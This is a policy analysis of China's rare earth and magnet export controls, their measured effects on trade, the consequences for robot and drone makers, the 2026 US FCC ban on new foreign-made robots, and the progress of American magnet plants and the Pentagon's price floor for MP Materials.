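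In August, the state-run China Daily's article *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) described tighter supervision of the whole supply chain. The measures it cites date from 2025, and it presents the licence for trade between foreign countries as a current requirement, although that rule is suspended.

| Date | Rule | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
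| 2023 | Gallium, germanium and graphite | Licences, all countries | In force |
| Dec 2023 | Technology catalogue | Ban on exporting magnet-making technology | In force |
| Dec 2024 | No. 46, clause 1 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Dec 2024 | No. 46, clause 2 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite to the US | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Apr 2025 | No. 18 | Seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
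| Oct 2025 | Nos. 55–58, 61 and 62 | Batteries, equipment, technology, more elements, trade abroad | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | No. 1 | Ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users | In force |

Because No. 18 classifies dysprosium magnets as dual-use items, China's bans on dual-use exports to the American and Japanese militaries cover them. A company that supplies robots to both warehouses and the US Army can lawfully buy these magnets only for the warehouse robots.

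### One licence application

If a German robot maker orders 350 kilograms of dysprosium magnets from a factory in Ningbo, enough for about 100 humanoids, the factory applies for the licence but depends on the German company for most of the paperwork.

The factory first classifies the magnets, and any dysprosium in the alloy puts them under a control number in the 1C905 series. It then applies online to MOFCOM with the sales contract, a technical description of the magnets, and a certificate naming the final user and the purpose. The German company must promise not to change the use or pass the magnets to anyone else without Beijing's permission. Sanderson cites a report that German carmakers had to include a letter with each batch promising that the magnets were not for military use.

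The regulations give MOFCOM 45 working days to decide, about nine weeks, not counting time officials spend consulting experts or inspecting the user. An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one final user and lasts up to a year. Established exporters can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years.

A factory that has a licence must still clear customs. It must state on the declaration whether the goods are controlled and, if they are, give the control number. If an officer questions the declaration, the goods stay in port until the exporter answers. Ordinary magnets can be held too, because nobody can tell by looking whether a magnet contains dysprosium, so some of the magnets delayed in 2025 probably never needed a licence.

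By the end of the licensing process, MOFCOM knows the buyer, its customer, and the grade, size and quantity of the magnets. An engineer could estimate a motor's torque from the dimensions of its magnets. Sanderson notes that many Western companies lack such a complete view of their own supply chains.

### The fall and recovery of 2025

Chinese customs recorded 4,785 tonnes of rare earth magnet exports in March 2025, 2,626 in April and 1,238 in May. Exports then rose to 3,188 tonnes in June and 5,577 in July. Shipments to the United States also fell and then rose, returning to their 2024 average by July. In the meantime, car factories in several countries had stopped production lines.

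Delays in processing licences could explain much of this pattern. For an exporter that applied on the first working day after 4 April, MOFCOM's review period of 45 working days ended around 11 June, and shipments recovered in June and July. But American and Chinese negotiators also met in Geneva in May and in London in June, so the timing fits a political decision equally well. The data cannot show how quickly MOFCOM would have processed applications without the talks.

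Over the whole year, magnet exports were higher than in 2024. Sanderson also reports record exports of 62,585 tonnes, up 12.9%, for rare earths "across the value chain". That total almost certainly leaves out magnets, since China exports more than 5,000 tonnes of them in an ordinary month. Both magnet exports and Sanderson's total rose in the year of the strictest controls China had yet applied.

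Magnet and rare earth exports have since diverged. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026. ПРАЙМ, a Russian news agency, reports in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) that rare earth exports from January to October were 8.7% lower by weight than a year earlier. If that figure also excludes magnets, China is exporting more magnets and less of the material that foreign magnet makers need.

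Among the heavy rare earths, China's exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025, and those of terbium oxide collapsed. The loss barely affected American factories at first because, as the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University points out, the United States had imported only traces of either element before the controls. It bought them inside finished products. Japan's magnet makers were affected much sooner, and the new American plants will be affected when they try to make heat-resistant grades.

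Yttrium, which protects jet engine parts from heat, is the only controlled element that American industry was buying in bulk. The center calculates that China's yttrium oxide exports to the United States fell by about 75% in 2025 and began to recover only in March 2026, five months after the truce. Suspending the October rules did not by itself restore supplies of goods under the April rule.

The controls also opened a gap between prices inside and outside China. Argus's European price for dysprosium oxide roughly tripled within weeks, to about $850 a kilogram in May 2025, while Johnston's figure for the year is $239. Adamas Intelligence questions how meaningful such prices are, because few trades take place outside China. For a robot maker, the difference is only about $25–55 per humanoid, based on Alden's estimates. It matters far more to anyone deciding whether to build a separation plant,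 because they could sell at the higher price for as long as the controls last.

### Shipments to the United States and Japan in 2026

Magnet exports to the United States are somewhat lower than before the controls. The center finds that they fell by 22% in the twelve months to April 2026. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives 512 tonnes for August, 20% less than in July. July was well above the monthly average since January 2023 of about 565 tonnes, and August was a little below it. A single month's fall just before a summit is weak evidence of pressure.

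Exports to Japan fell further and for longer. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国7月对日稀土磁体出口减半* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik using Chinese customs data, shows that China exported more than 200 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to Japan every month from July 2025 to February 2026. Exports then fell to just over 180 tonnes in March, about 120 in May and June, and 111 in July. According to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*, China's magnet exports to the whole world fell by only 3.6% in July. Exports to Japan partly recovered in August, but China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports a further decline because it compares the figure with August 2025.

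| Chinese magnet exports | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, July | about 5,580 t | 5,375 t | −3.6% | News On Japan; 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 |
| United States, August | about 590 t | 512 t | −13% | MiningMX |
| Japan, July | about 230 t | 111 t | −52% | News On Japan |
| Japan, August | 256 t | 212 t | −17% | China Economic Review |

Japan makes its own magnets, so it is exposed to restrictions on rare earth materials as well as on finished magnets. China's exports of rare earth compounds to Japan were 48% lower in August than a year before. China has restricted magnets without cutting them off, but it sent Japan no tungsten carbide, which toolmakers need for cutting metal, in the six months to July. The 2026 restrictions show up clearly in China's own data, whereas scholars still argue over whether the 2010 halt appears in customs records at all.

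### What the customs codes leave out

The magnet figures exclude magnets that leave China inside motors, cars or robots, which are recorded under the codes for those products. The center uses car imports to illustrate how much this leaves out. The United States imported 451,575 electric cars in 2025, mostly from Mexico and Germany, and each car motor holds 1–2 kilograms of magnet. At one motor per car, they contained 450–900 tonnes of magnets, equal to 7–13% of a normal year's direct imports from China. Nearly all these cars came from countries that buy their magnets from China.

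The same gap makes it hard to tell from customs data how the spring of 2025 affected robot makers. A foreign robot company that could not get magnets might have bought complete Chinese actuators instead, which customs would record as electric motors. The magnet statistics would then show a drop in trade even though the company had become more dependent on China.

The codes also do not separate magnets by composition. No. 18 gives reference customs codes for dysprosium metal and oxide but none for magnets containing dysprosium, because the magnet code covers rare earth magnets of every grade. So nobody outside the licensing system can tell whether the recovery in July 2025 included heat-resistant grades or was mostly ordinary magnets. Exports could recover fully in tonnes while makers of heavy-duty robot joints still faced a shortage.

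Broader categories can mislead even more. China Daily reports that exports of rare earths and related products to the United States fell by 49% in June 2026, to 1,700 tonnes, a drop of about 1,600. The United States had bought only 353 tonnes of magnets in June 2025, so most of the drop must have been in cheap bulk materials such as lanthanum, which is used in oil refining and is not under Chinese export controls. China Daily also reports that exports to the Netherlands more than doubled, to 1,400 tonnes. Customs records do not necessarily show where goods end up, so some of that may have gone on from Dutch ports to other countries.

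Robot makers buy too few magnets to show up in the customs data. All the humanoids built in 2025 used magnets equal to less than 2% of China's exports in an ordinary month. Beijing could refuse licenses to every foreign humanoid maker for a year without noticeably changing the monthly totals. The only public evidence on whether it is refusing them comes from the companies.

### A lever or a conservation measure?

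Beijing may have introduced the April rule to gain a means of putting pressure on other countries, or to keep scarce heavy rare earths for its own industry while supply from Myanmar was in doubt. Sanderson takes both explanations seriously but interviewed no Chinese officials, so the evidence for either is indirect.

Conservation explains several of China's choices well. The list includes dysprosium and terbium, which China is short of, but leaves out neodymium and praseodymium, which are more plentiful. In August 2025 Beijing brought imported ore under its production quotas for the first time, as a government worried about total supply might. It also kept the April rule when it suspended the October ones, which suggests that it values the April controls for more than bargaining.

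Conservation does not explain the controls on samarium well, however, because samarium does not depend on the southern clays. By Sanderson's figures, ordinary bastnaesite ore contains about 27 times as much samarium as dysprosium, and China mines a great deal of bastnaesite. Like the others on the list, samarium has military uses, since samarium-cobalt magnets go into missile guidance. A government trying to conserve dysprosium would also have reason to limit exports of magnets that contain it, but China has been exporting record amounts of magnets.

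The figures for Japan are the strongest evidence of political use. Magnet sales to Japan halved while sales to the rest of the world barely changed, which a shortage of dysprosium would not explain. The decline began after a public quarrel over Taiwan and a ban that named Japan. Xi had hinted at this kind of pressure in May 2019, during Trump's first trade war, by visiting the magnet maker JL Mag. State media then asked whether rare earths would become a counter-weapon.

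Sanderson argues that Beijing wants to sell finished magnets, keep the raw materials for Chinese magnet factories, and deny both to foreign militaries. This accounts for more of the evidence than either reading alone. It would explain why oxide exports collapsed while magnet exports grew. Scarcity in Myanmar may have influenced the timing of the oxide restrictions and added to the reasons for them. Politics also affects which countries get licences quickly.

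Sanderson expects the April rule to survive any trade deal. If its purpose is partly to protect Chinese industry, no American concession on tariffs or chips would remove the reason for it. Foreign robot makers can reasonably hope for faster licences, but they should probably design machines and choose suppliers as if they will always need licences.

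## Reports from robot and drone makers, and the American ban on new foreign robots

Evidence of what the restrictions do to robot makers has to come from the companies, because customs data cannot show it. Their executives have reasons to exaggerate. An executive who is behind schedule can blame a foreign supplier, and one who sells to the American government may gain by looking like a victim of Beijing. A complaint is more credible when someone with different interests confirms it, or when making it harms the company.

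### Tesla's arm actuators

Elon Musk told investors on Tesla's April 2025 earnings call that China's rare earth export restrictions had affected the Optimus robot because its arm actuators use permanent magnets. According to Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025), he also said that getting a licence required assuring Beijing that the magnets were not for military use.

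The call took place less than three weeks after China issued the April rule, well within the official time limit for licence decisions, so Tesla could not yet have known whether it was being refused a licence or just waiting for a decision. Musk did not say how many robots were delayed. His remark is believable because the rule covers magnets containing dysprosium and China's magnet exports fell by 45% in April, but neither fact confirms that a shortage delayed Optimus.

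Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 but fell far short. According to MERICS, all makers outside China built only about 1,400 humanoids that year. Press reports traced much of Tesla's delay to the hands and forearms, which engineers had to redesign, and in January 2026 Musk still described the robot as being in research and development. At 3.5 kilograms of magnets each, 5,000 robots would have needed 17.5 tonnes, about what China ships to the United States on an ordinary day. Total magnet exports had also recovered by July 2025. The export licences probably delayed Tesla by some weeks or months in the spring, and the engineering problems delayed it longer.

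### Skydio's batteries

The case of Skydio, an American drone maker, is better documented. In October 2024 China's foreign ministry named the company in sanctions that it presented as a response to American arms sales to Taiwan. At the end of the month Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said the sanctions had cut the company off from its battery supplier. Skydio would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect a new supplier before the spring of 2025. Bry said the company's only customer in Taiwan was the national fire agency. Bethel and colleagues cite the case as evidence that American dependence on foreign parts has already proved fragile.

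The main facts are hard to doubt. Bry stood to gain from public sympathy, but Beijing published the sanctions itself, and his company revealed a weakness to competitors by telling customers they would get one battery per drone.

After the cut-off, Skydio expected to need about half a year to replace its batteries, which is surprisingly long given that Korean and Japanese firms make plenty of cells. The reason is probably that a drone's battery is a pack shaped, wired and tested for one aircraft. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess at the replacement time even for a part with many possible makers. A robot maker that lost its joint actuators could hardly expect to replace them faster.

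Beijing put pressure on Skydio by sanctioning the company, without an export licensing rule for batteries. Any government can impose such sanctions on a company whose suppliers are on its territory. The pressure was over Skydio's choice of customers, and American arms sales to Taiwan continued.

### Carmakers and surveys of firms

Carmakers' reports from 2025 are easier to check than Musk's because workers, suppliers and investors can all see a stopped assembly line. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki halted most production of its Swift in Japan later that month. Most humanoid makers outside China still build in small batches, so a shortage shows up only as a delayed prototype. The lack of reported stoppages among them is therefore weak evidence that they avoided the shortage.

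Industry-wide counts can mislead because of their timing and coverage, though they look more objective. In early June 2025 CLEPA, the European association of car parts makers, said that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications filed since April. Even the earliest applications were still within the official limit of 45 working days, so most of the rest were probably just pending. The figure measures delay and can't be used to tell how many applications Beijing meant to refuse.

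Surveys can also mislead because firms with a grievance are more likely to answer. In Japan's 2010 survey, all 31 of the rare earth traders that replied reported trouble, but 86 of the 152 firms surveyed did not reply, so the true share affected could be anywhere from 20% to 77%. The survey is good evidence that a disruption happened, but it leaves the extent very uncertain.

Robot makers outside China are few enough that a survey could reach nearly all of them. Asking for the dates and outcomes of their licence applications would reveal more than asking whether they had suffered. Their future needs are harder to estimate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the US government's inquiry into robot imports that demand forecasts are "inherently speculative" because most humanoid development is at an early stage.

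### Unitree in American laboratories

American robotics' dependence on Chinese hardware is clearest in universities. Bethel and colleagues, five academic roboticists and one person from the Computing Research Association, report that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market. Universities, research institutes and individual developers bought 74% of them, and industrial users bought 9%.

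Price is the main reason buyers choose Unitree's robots. Over six years the company cut the price of its robot dogs from $45,000 to under $2,000, and it sells the G1 humanoid for about $13,500. Spot, the robot dog from Boston Dynamics, cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020. A laboratory with $75,000 could buy one Spot or five G1s. A company abroad turned American work on four-legged robots, funded by the US Army's research laboratory, into a cheap product, and the American version now sells for roughly sixty times as much.

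American robots also depend on imports. Nobody in the United States winds motors for humanoids, and Bethel and colleagues list batteries, cameras, sensors, wiring and onboard computers as other parts that usually come from abroad. They compare the task of replacing these imports to the American campaign to build drones at home, which began in 2020 and is still incomplete.

Robotics researchers wrote the paper to win federal money for their field. But its account of dependence agrees with what commercial analysts have found. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) reports that even American makers that build much of their robots in-house, such as Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, rely on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare earths.

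### The rule of 28 July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robot from the American market. Nearly every electronic device needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it may not authorise, which began with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The law requires the FCC to list whatever the national security agencies identify as an unacceptable risk.

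The agencies cited dependence on foreign supply and the danger that someone could spy through a robot or take control of it. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a recent incident in which an intruder gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the definition covers any machine that moves over the ground at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its docking station, and has a sensor, a network connection and software to control it. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots, vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The FCC confirmed in August that it may also include guided vehicles that follow fixed paths around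 warehouses. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, road vehicles, medical devices, underwater vehicles and drones, which have had their own entry on the list since December 2025.

The rule applies only to new models. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, shops can keep importing and selling models the commission has already authorised, owners can keep their robots, and federal agencies can buy any robot. The exemption for agencies is odd in a rule about national security, though agencies have their own procurement rules. Makers of authorised robots may not change the hardware, but they may send out software updates until at least January 2029.

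A maker of foreign robots can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval of a new model. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that applicants must state how many people they will hire in the United States, how many square feet of factory space they will add and how much they will invest, and must report progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The department can withdraw an approval if a company breaks its promises, and that company can never apply again.

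### When an American-assembled robot counts as foreign

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it meets the standard that federal agencies use for buying American goods. The company must manufacture it in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, rising to more than 75% from 2029. The company's nationality does not matter. Components from allies also count as foreign, so a German actuator is treated the same as a Chinese one.

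Let *a* be the share of parts cost that goes on actuators, *x* the share of the actuator spending that goes abroad, and *y* the same for all the other parts. The robot counts as foreign if

a × x + (1 − a) × y ≥ 0.35

and the limit falls to 0.25 in 2029. The table uses the published range for actuators, 40–70% of parts cost, and includes the 61% that the Huafu analysts estimate for the joints and hands of Optimus. It gives the foreign share of actuator spending at which a robot would start to count as foreign.

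| Actuators' share of parts cost | Other parts all American, to 2028 | Other parts all American, from 2029 | Half the other parts foreign, to 2028 | Half the other parts foreign, from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 63% | 13% | Always foreign |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 20% | Always foreign |
| 61% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 9% |
| 70% | 50% | 36% | 29% | 14% |

A robot with a complete set of Chinese actuators fails in every row. The last two columns are more realistic because cameras, batteries and computers also come mostly from abroad. Under those assumptions, an American company can import at most 29% of its actuators by value. The Nvidia computers in many robots probably count as foreign too if they are made in Asia.

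The test is based on the cost of parts, so cheap imports have little effect on the result. The G1's joints cost about $4,000. An American company could use a full set of them in a robot that still counted as domestic if its other parts were American and cost more than about $7,400. The G1's other parts cost about $2,000, so a company could pass the test by combining the Chinese joints with more expensive American parts. From 2029, the other parts would have to cost more than $12,000.

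The test hardly applies to magnets. Officials usually ask where a component was manufactured and do not trace what went into it. The full cost of an actuator assembled in Ohio with a Chinese magnet would therefore count as American.

American robot makers could avoid China's magnet licensing by buying complete actuators there, but the American rule now penalises that purchase. A company that assembles actuators at home instead needs loose magnets, and for heavy-duty joints it needs the kind that Beijing licenses. Until magnet plants outside China can supply that kind, the American rule leaves such a company more exposed to China refusing a licence than it was before.

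Lawyers also disagree about whether a waiver in the procurement rules offers a way round the test. The rules waive the domestic-content requirement when federal agencies buy goods that are already sold commercially. If the waiver also applies to this test, any robot assembled in the United States and already on commercial sale could pass, wherever its parts come from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) argues that it does not apply, because the waiver covers purchases by agencies while the Covered List governs sales and imports. The foundation asked the FCC to say so.

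### Who pays first

The think tank's article also gives the fullest defence of the ban. It argues that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap, open humanoid while competing with subsidised Chinese ones, and that closing the market creates the demand for an "American Unitree". It also argues that acting now is cheaper than replacing millions of foreign robots later. Huawei's case gives this some support, since American and European networks have spent years removing its equipment, which was cheap to install.

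Critics reply that the restriction will hurt the United States before it brings any benefit. IDC modelled a restriction lasting until 2030 and compared the result with its earlier forecast.

| American market, gap to earlier forecast | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning robots | −4% | −18% |
| Professional and commercial robots | −29% | −43% |
| Humanoids | −41% | −58% |

IDC's figures for humanoids appear to be numbers of robots rather than revenue. The revenue loss is larger, at nearly four fifths of the amount expected for 2030. *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the 58% as revenue and attributes $6 billion of lost sales to humanoids, but IDC's $6 billion covers all three categories over five years.

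IDC calls this its worst case, although it generously assumes that foreign vendors will keep their authorised models competitive partly by updating the hardware, which the rule does not allow. But the scenario would be too pessimistic if the Department of War approved many applications. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Reuters as reporting that officials expect to exempt many suppliers from countries other than China, as they did with drones and routers.

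IDC does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production before the end of 2028. By then, applications for conditional approval will have been closed for almost a year, and the domestic-content threshold will be about to rise to 75%. An American company that relies on foreign actuators has to plan for both dates before it knows what its robots will cost to make at scale.

In October the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver from the ban, after the company said that it needed to update the guided vehicles in its American chip factories and that no domestic alternative existed. Ganglani also cites a report that American start-ups have carried robot parts from China in their luggage. The ban cannot be the direct reason, because it does not cover parts sold separately. Tariffs or customs delays are more likely.

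The effect on research is in dispute. Bethel and colleagues write that universities have no clear way to obtain newer foreign models, because the regulations do not list academic research as a ground for admitting them. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that a company or university can import up to 4,000 units of each model for testing, evaluation or product development, and considers that limit too lenient. The FCC has proposed cutting it to 40. Both accounts may be right, since a laboratory that tests a robot fits the exemption more easily than one that uses the robot to study something else. The dispute matters less for now because all of Unitree's main models already have authorisation, but it will matter more when Unitree releases their successors.

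Bethel and colleagues accept that the security risk is real. They object mainly to the timing, and want restrictions to phase in as affordable American alternatives appear. They would also rather certify components by testing than by origin. They point out that shutting out foreign robots makes it harder for Americans to study how those robots work, which is the skill needed to find a hidden backdoor. Their worries about ownership seem overstated. They treat it as unresolved whether the rule covers Boston Dynamics, which South Korea's Hyundai owns, but the FCC's notice identifies robots by where they are produced, not by the producer's nationality.

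### Market access as a threat

The United States can counter China's control over magnets by denying Chinese robot makers American customers. The strength of that threat depends on how much those companies would lose, and Unitree's share prospectus gives some idea. Ma (2026), in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, reports that the American share of the company's revenue fell from 19.5% to 13.3% between the last two reporting periods. If the latest period is 2025, for which Hannover Messe's *Evaluated, Locked Out, Deployed* gives revenue of 1.70 billion yuan, American sales were worth about 226 million yuan, or roughly $30 million. Unitree's total revenue more than quadrupled that year, so it could absorb the loss.

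Investors did not seem alarmed by the American ban. Unitree listed in Shanghai about three weeks later and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, and its shares closed at about 857 times the profit expected for 2026. Only a tenth of the company was on sale, so the price reflected scarcity more than investors' view of the ban, but a serious threat to the business should still have lowered the price.

Chinese vendors can also sell elsewhere. In the categories IDC tracks, the United States accounts for 18% of world demand and Europe for more than twice that. IDC expects Chinese companies to shift their efforts to Britain, France, Germany and eastern Europe, and it barely changes its forecast for China itself. Chinese makers would be under much more pressure if Europe joined the ban.

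The ban is also less useful as leverage because Washington has already imposed it. The remaining threat is to withdraw existing authorisations, which Unitree's prospectus names as a risk. That would stop sales of the G1, and the American researchers who buy it would be affected first. Washington could also offer conditional approvals for Chinese models, but it would then have to explain why robots it had called an unacceptable risk had become acceptable.

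China's commerce ministry responded within two days in a statement published by Xinhua. It said the measure discriminated against Chinese companies despite its non-discriminatory label, and complained that the FCC had ignored China's repeated protests and restraint. It demanded that Washington withdraw the measure and threatened resolute countermeasures if it did not. Stan (2026), in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, identifies rare earths and access to the Chinese market for Tesla and Nvidia as the obvious means of retaliation.

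The ministry does not appear to have followed the threat with any measure aimed openly at the ban. The August dip in magnet exports to the United States is too weak to count as evidence of retaliation, and Beijing has since extended the suspension of its October 2025 rules. American robot makers now have to choose between Chinese actuators that count against them and Chinese magnets that need a licence. Beijing has good reason to hold back, because a cut-off would give these companies a strong incentive to find suppliers outside China.

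## Magnet, motor and battery plants outside China: plans against output

An American robot maker that gave up Chinese magnets and actuators today would have to depend on factories that are mostly unfinished or newly opened. Tonnes produced and import shares are better measures of diversification than the ones governments tend to use, which are their own promised funding and companies' announced capacity. Production and import shares have changed little so far, and China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026.

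New plants can change that, because China's dominance comes more from its factories than from its geology. Akimitsu compared reserves, mining and refining for several minerals and found that reserves were the least concentrated and refining the most. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts rare earth reserves at 44 million tonnes in China, 21 million in Brazil and 16 million in Malaysia. China's dominance is harder to reduce in heavy rare earths, because few mines outside China and Myanmar yield much of them.

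### American magnet plants

CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion that the Trump administration has committed to rare earths, while Sanderson counts almost $3 billion. Most of the gap is probably due to letters of intent, which show that an agency is willing to lend but do not oblige it to. Letters for the projects that CSIS lists total about $5.3 billion: $1.6 billion for the American company USA Rare Earth and $3.7 billion from the Export-Import Bank, most of it for projects in Australia.

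Capacity figures are similarly uncertain. Sanderson cites an estimate by the magnet specialist John Ormerod that companies have announced, planned or started building up to 50,000 tonnes of sintered magnet capacity in the United States, which could be available by 2030. The table lists the best-known projects and their announced capacities.

| Plant | Announced capacity per year | Progress and main customers |
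|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Independence (Texas) | 1,000 t, rising to 3,000 t | First shipments to General Motors (GM) due by the end of 2026, to Apple in 2027 |
| MP Materials, 10X (Texas) | 7,000 t | Commissioning due in late 2028; the Pentagon may buy the entire output |
| Vulcan Elements (North Carolina) | 10,000 t | $620 million in Pentagon debt financing |
| USA Rare Earth (Oklahoma) | 4,800 t | $1.6 billion letter of intent, January 2026 |
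| Noveon (Texas) | 2,000 t | Multi-year supply agreement with GM, August 2025 |
| Vacuumschmelze (South Carolina) | 2,000 t at first | Opened in 2025; long-term supply agreement with GM |

These targets add up to about 29,000 tonnes, so the other 21,000 would have to come from later expansions and earlier-stage projects. Output is much lower. MP had shipped no saleable magnets by the end of September 2026. If Noveon and Vacuumschmelze had run at full capacity all year, they would have made 4,000 tonnes, or 8% of the 2030 figure, but new magnet plants rarely do so in their first years.

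The companies probably won't build all 50,000 tonnes of planned capacity. Making that many magnets would take about 17,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide a year, more than two and a half times what Mountain Pass should produce at full capacity. Sanderson puts American magnet imports at around 3,000 tonnes a year, which looks too low, since Chinese customs alone record more than 500 tonnes a month going to the United States. Even if imports are 6,000–7,000 tonnes a year, planned output is about seven times that, far more than buyers would need unless American factories start making many of the motors that now arrive inside cars and appliances.

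MP Materials is the furthest along in building a supply chain from mine to magnet. Griffin (2026) reports in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the company made 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter, 41% more than a year earlier. That is enough for about 3,000 tonnes of magnets, so NdPr oxide is no longer the company's constraint. Its finance chief expects magnet sales to stay modest and uneven until the second half of 2027 and the business to show its full earning power in 2028.

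MP and GM announced their partnership in December 2021, so their first commercial magnets will have taken about five years. Vacuumschmelze opened its South Carolina plant less than three years after signing its agreement with GM in January 2023, but it had already made magnets in Germany for decades.

Sources disagree about the capacity of 10X. The Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* gives 7,000 tonnes, which brings MP's total to 10,000 when added to Independence. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* gives 10,000 for 10X alone, probably by confusing the plant with the company's total. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, says customers have contracted for all of its output. GM buys from three of the companies in the table, and a firm building a few thousand humanoids will struggle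 to get their attention.

### How the Pentagon's price floor works

To protect MP from the kind of price fall that bankrupted Molycorp, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) signed an agreement in July 2025 that guarantees the company $110 a kilogram for NdPr over ten years, starting that October. Deese, Khan and Reese (2026), in *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience*, set out how it works:

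1. Each quarter has a benchmark, an average of the prices that the Beijing agency Asian Metal publishes for NdPr oxide.
2. If the benchmark is below $110, the department pays MP the difference on every kilogram that MP sold or stockpiled. The Payne Institute adds that material MP uses in its own magnets also counts.
3. If the benchmark is above $110, neither side pays anything until 10X reaches full capacity.
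4. After that, MP pays the department 30% of the amount above $110.

MP now sells about 1,000 tonnes a quarter. On the day of the deal the Chinese price was about $63 a kilogram, according to Argus Media. At that price the department would owe:

(110 − 63) × 1,000,000 kg = $47 million for the quarter

If the price were $130, the department would owe nothing, and neither would MP. Once 10X is at full capacity, MP would owe:

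0.30 × (130 − 110) × 1,000,000 kg = $6 million for the quarter

The department therefore covers any shortfall in full but would get back less than a third of any excess. So far its payments have shrunk as prices rose. MP Materials (2026) reported $42.3 million in payments for the first quarter, on top of $71.1 million from selling NdPr, and Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Q2 2026 earnings summary* gives $17.6 million for the second. For the fourth quarter, MP expects payments of about $8 a kilogram, or roughly $8 million, and a selling price of about $100 a kilogram. The expected payment differs from the $10 shortfall at that price because it also depends on the benchmark and the mix of products.

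Without the floor, MP's mining and refining business would have lost money in the first quarter, when its adjusted earnings of $36.7 million were less than the government's payment. By the third quarter the company as a whole was making an adjusted profit. Lazenby (2026), in *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*, attributes this partly to higher sales volumes.

Under a separate guarantee for 10X, the department will buy up to all of the plant's magnets at cost and make up any shortfall if the plant earns less than $140 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. Project Blue's *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner* adds that this threshold rises by 2% a year. Spread over 7,000 tonnes, $140 million is $20 per kilogram of magnet, or $70 for a humanoid with 3.5 kilograms. This would add little to the cost of a robot, so robot makers could afford such magnets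 if they could get them.

Deese and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost taxpayers about $1.5 billion in today's money, with a range of $0.9–2.7 billion. The central estimate is about 90% of what MP needs to invest, compared with 25–33% for federal support to the chipmaker Intel. They object that the money keeps one company in business without helping others enter the market, and would prefer price insurance that any producer could bid for. Wu (2025), in *Unpacking the Department of Defense and MP Materials Critical Minerals Partnership*, also worries about a monopoly but points out that MP was the only American producer already operating, which made it the least risky choice. Both points seem right, because a government in a hurry had only MP to choose from but will want several producers five years from now.

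### How China can slow new plants

The simplest method is raising the production quotas. Beijing increased them substantially in 2023 and 2024, when the mining quota reached 270,000 tonnes, and Sanderson concludes that this helped hold prices down and hurt projects abroad. Since 2025, tighter quotas and growing demand have raised Chinese prices, which makes it easier for newcomers to start, but Beijing could reverse that within a year.

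The price floor protects MP from such a move by passing the cost to Washington. At MP's planned output of 6,075 tonnes a year, each $10 fall in the benchmark below $110 a kilogram costs the department another $61 million a year. Wu calculates a bill of about $304 million a year at $60 a kilogram. Together with the $140 million guaranteed to 10X, that would take up about 60% of the legal limit on the fund that Wu expects to pay for much of the deal. A long slump could put companies without a floor out of business.

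Low prices would also hurt China's own refiners. By Deese and colleagues' figures, world supply of NdPr is roughly 43,000–65,000 tonnes a year. If China refines 90% of it, a price cut of $10 per kilogram would cost its refiners $400–600 million a year. Most of that would go to Chinese magnet makers through cheaper material, so China as a whole would lose much less. Still, Sanderson thinks Beijing wants refiners profitable enough to pay for research, which is a reason not to keep prices low for long.

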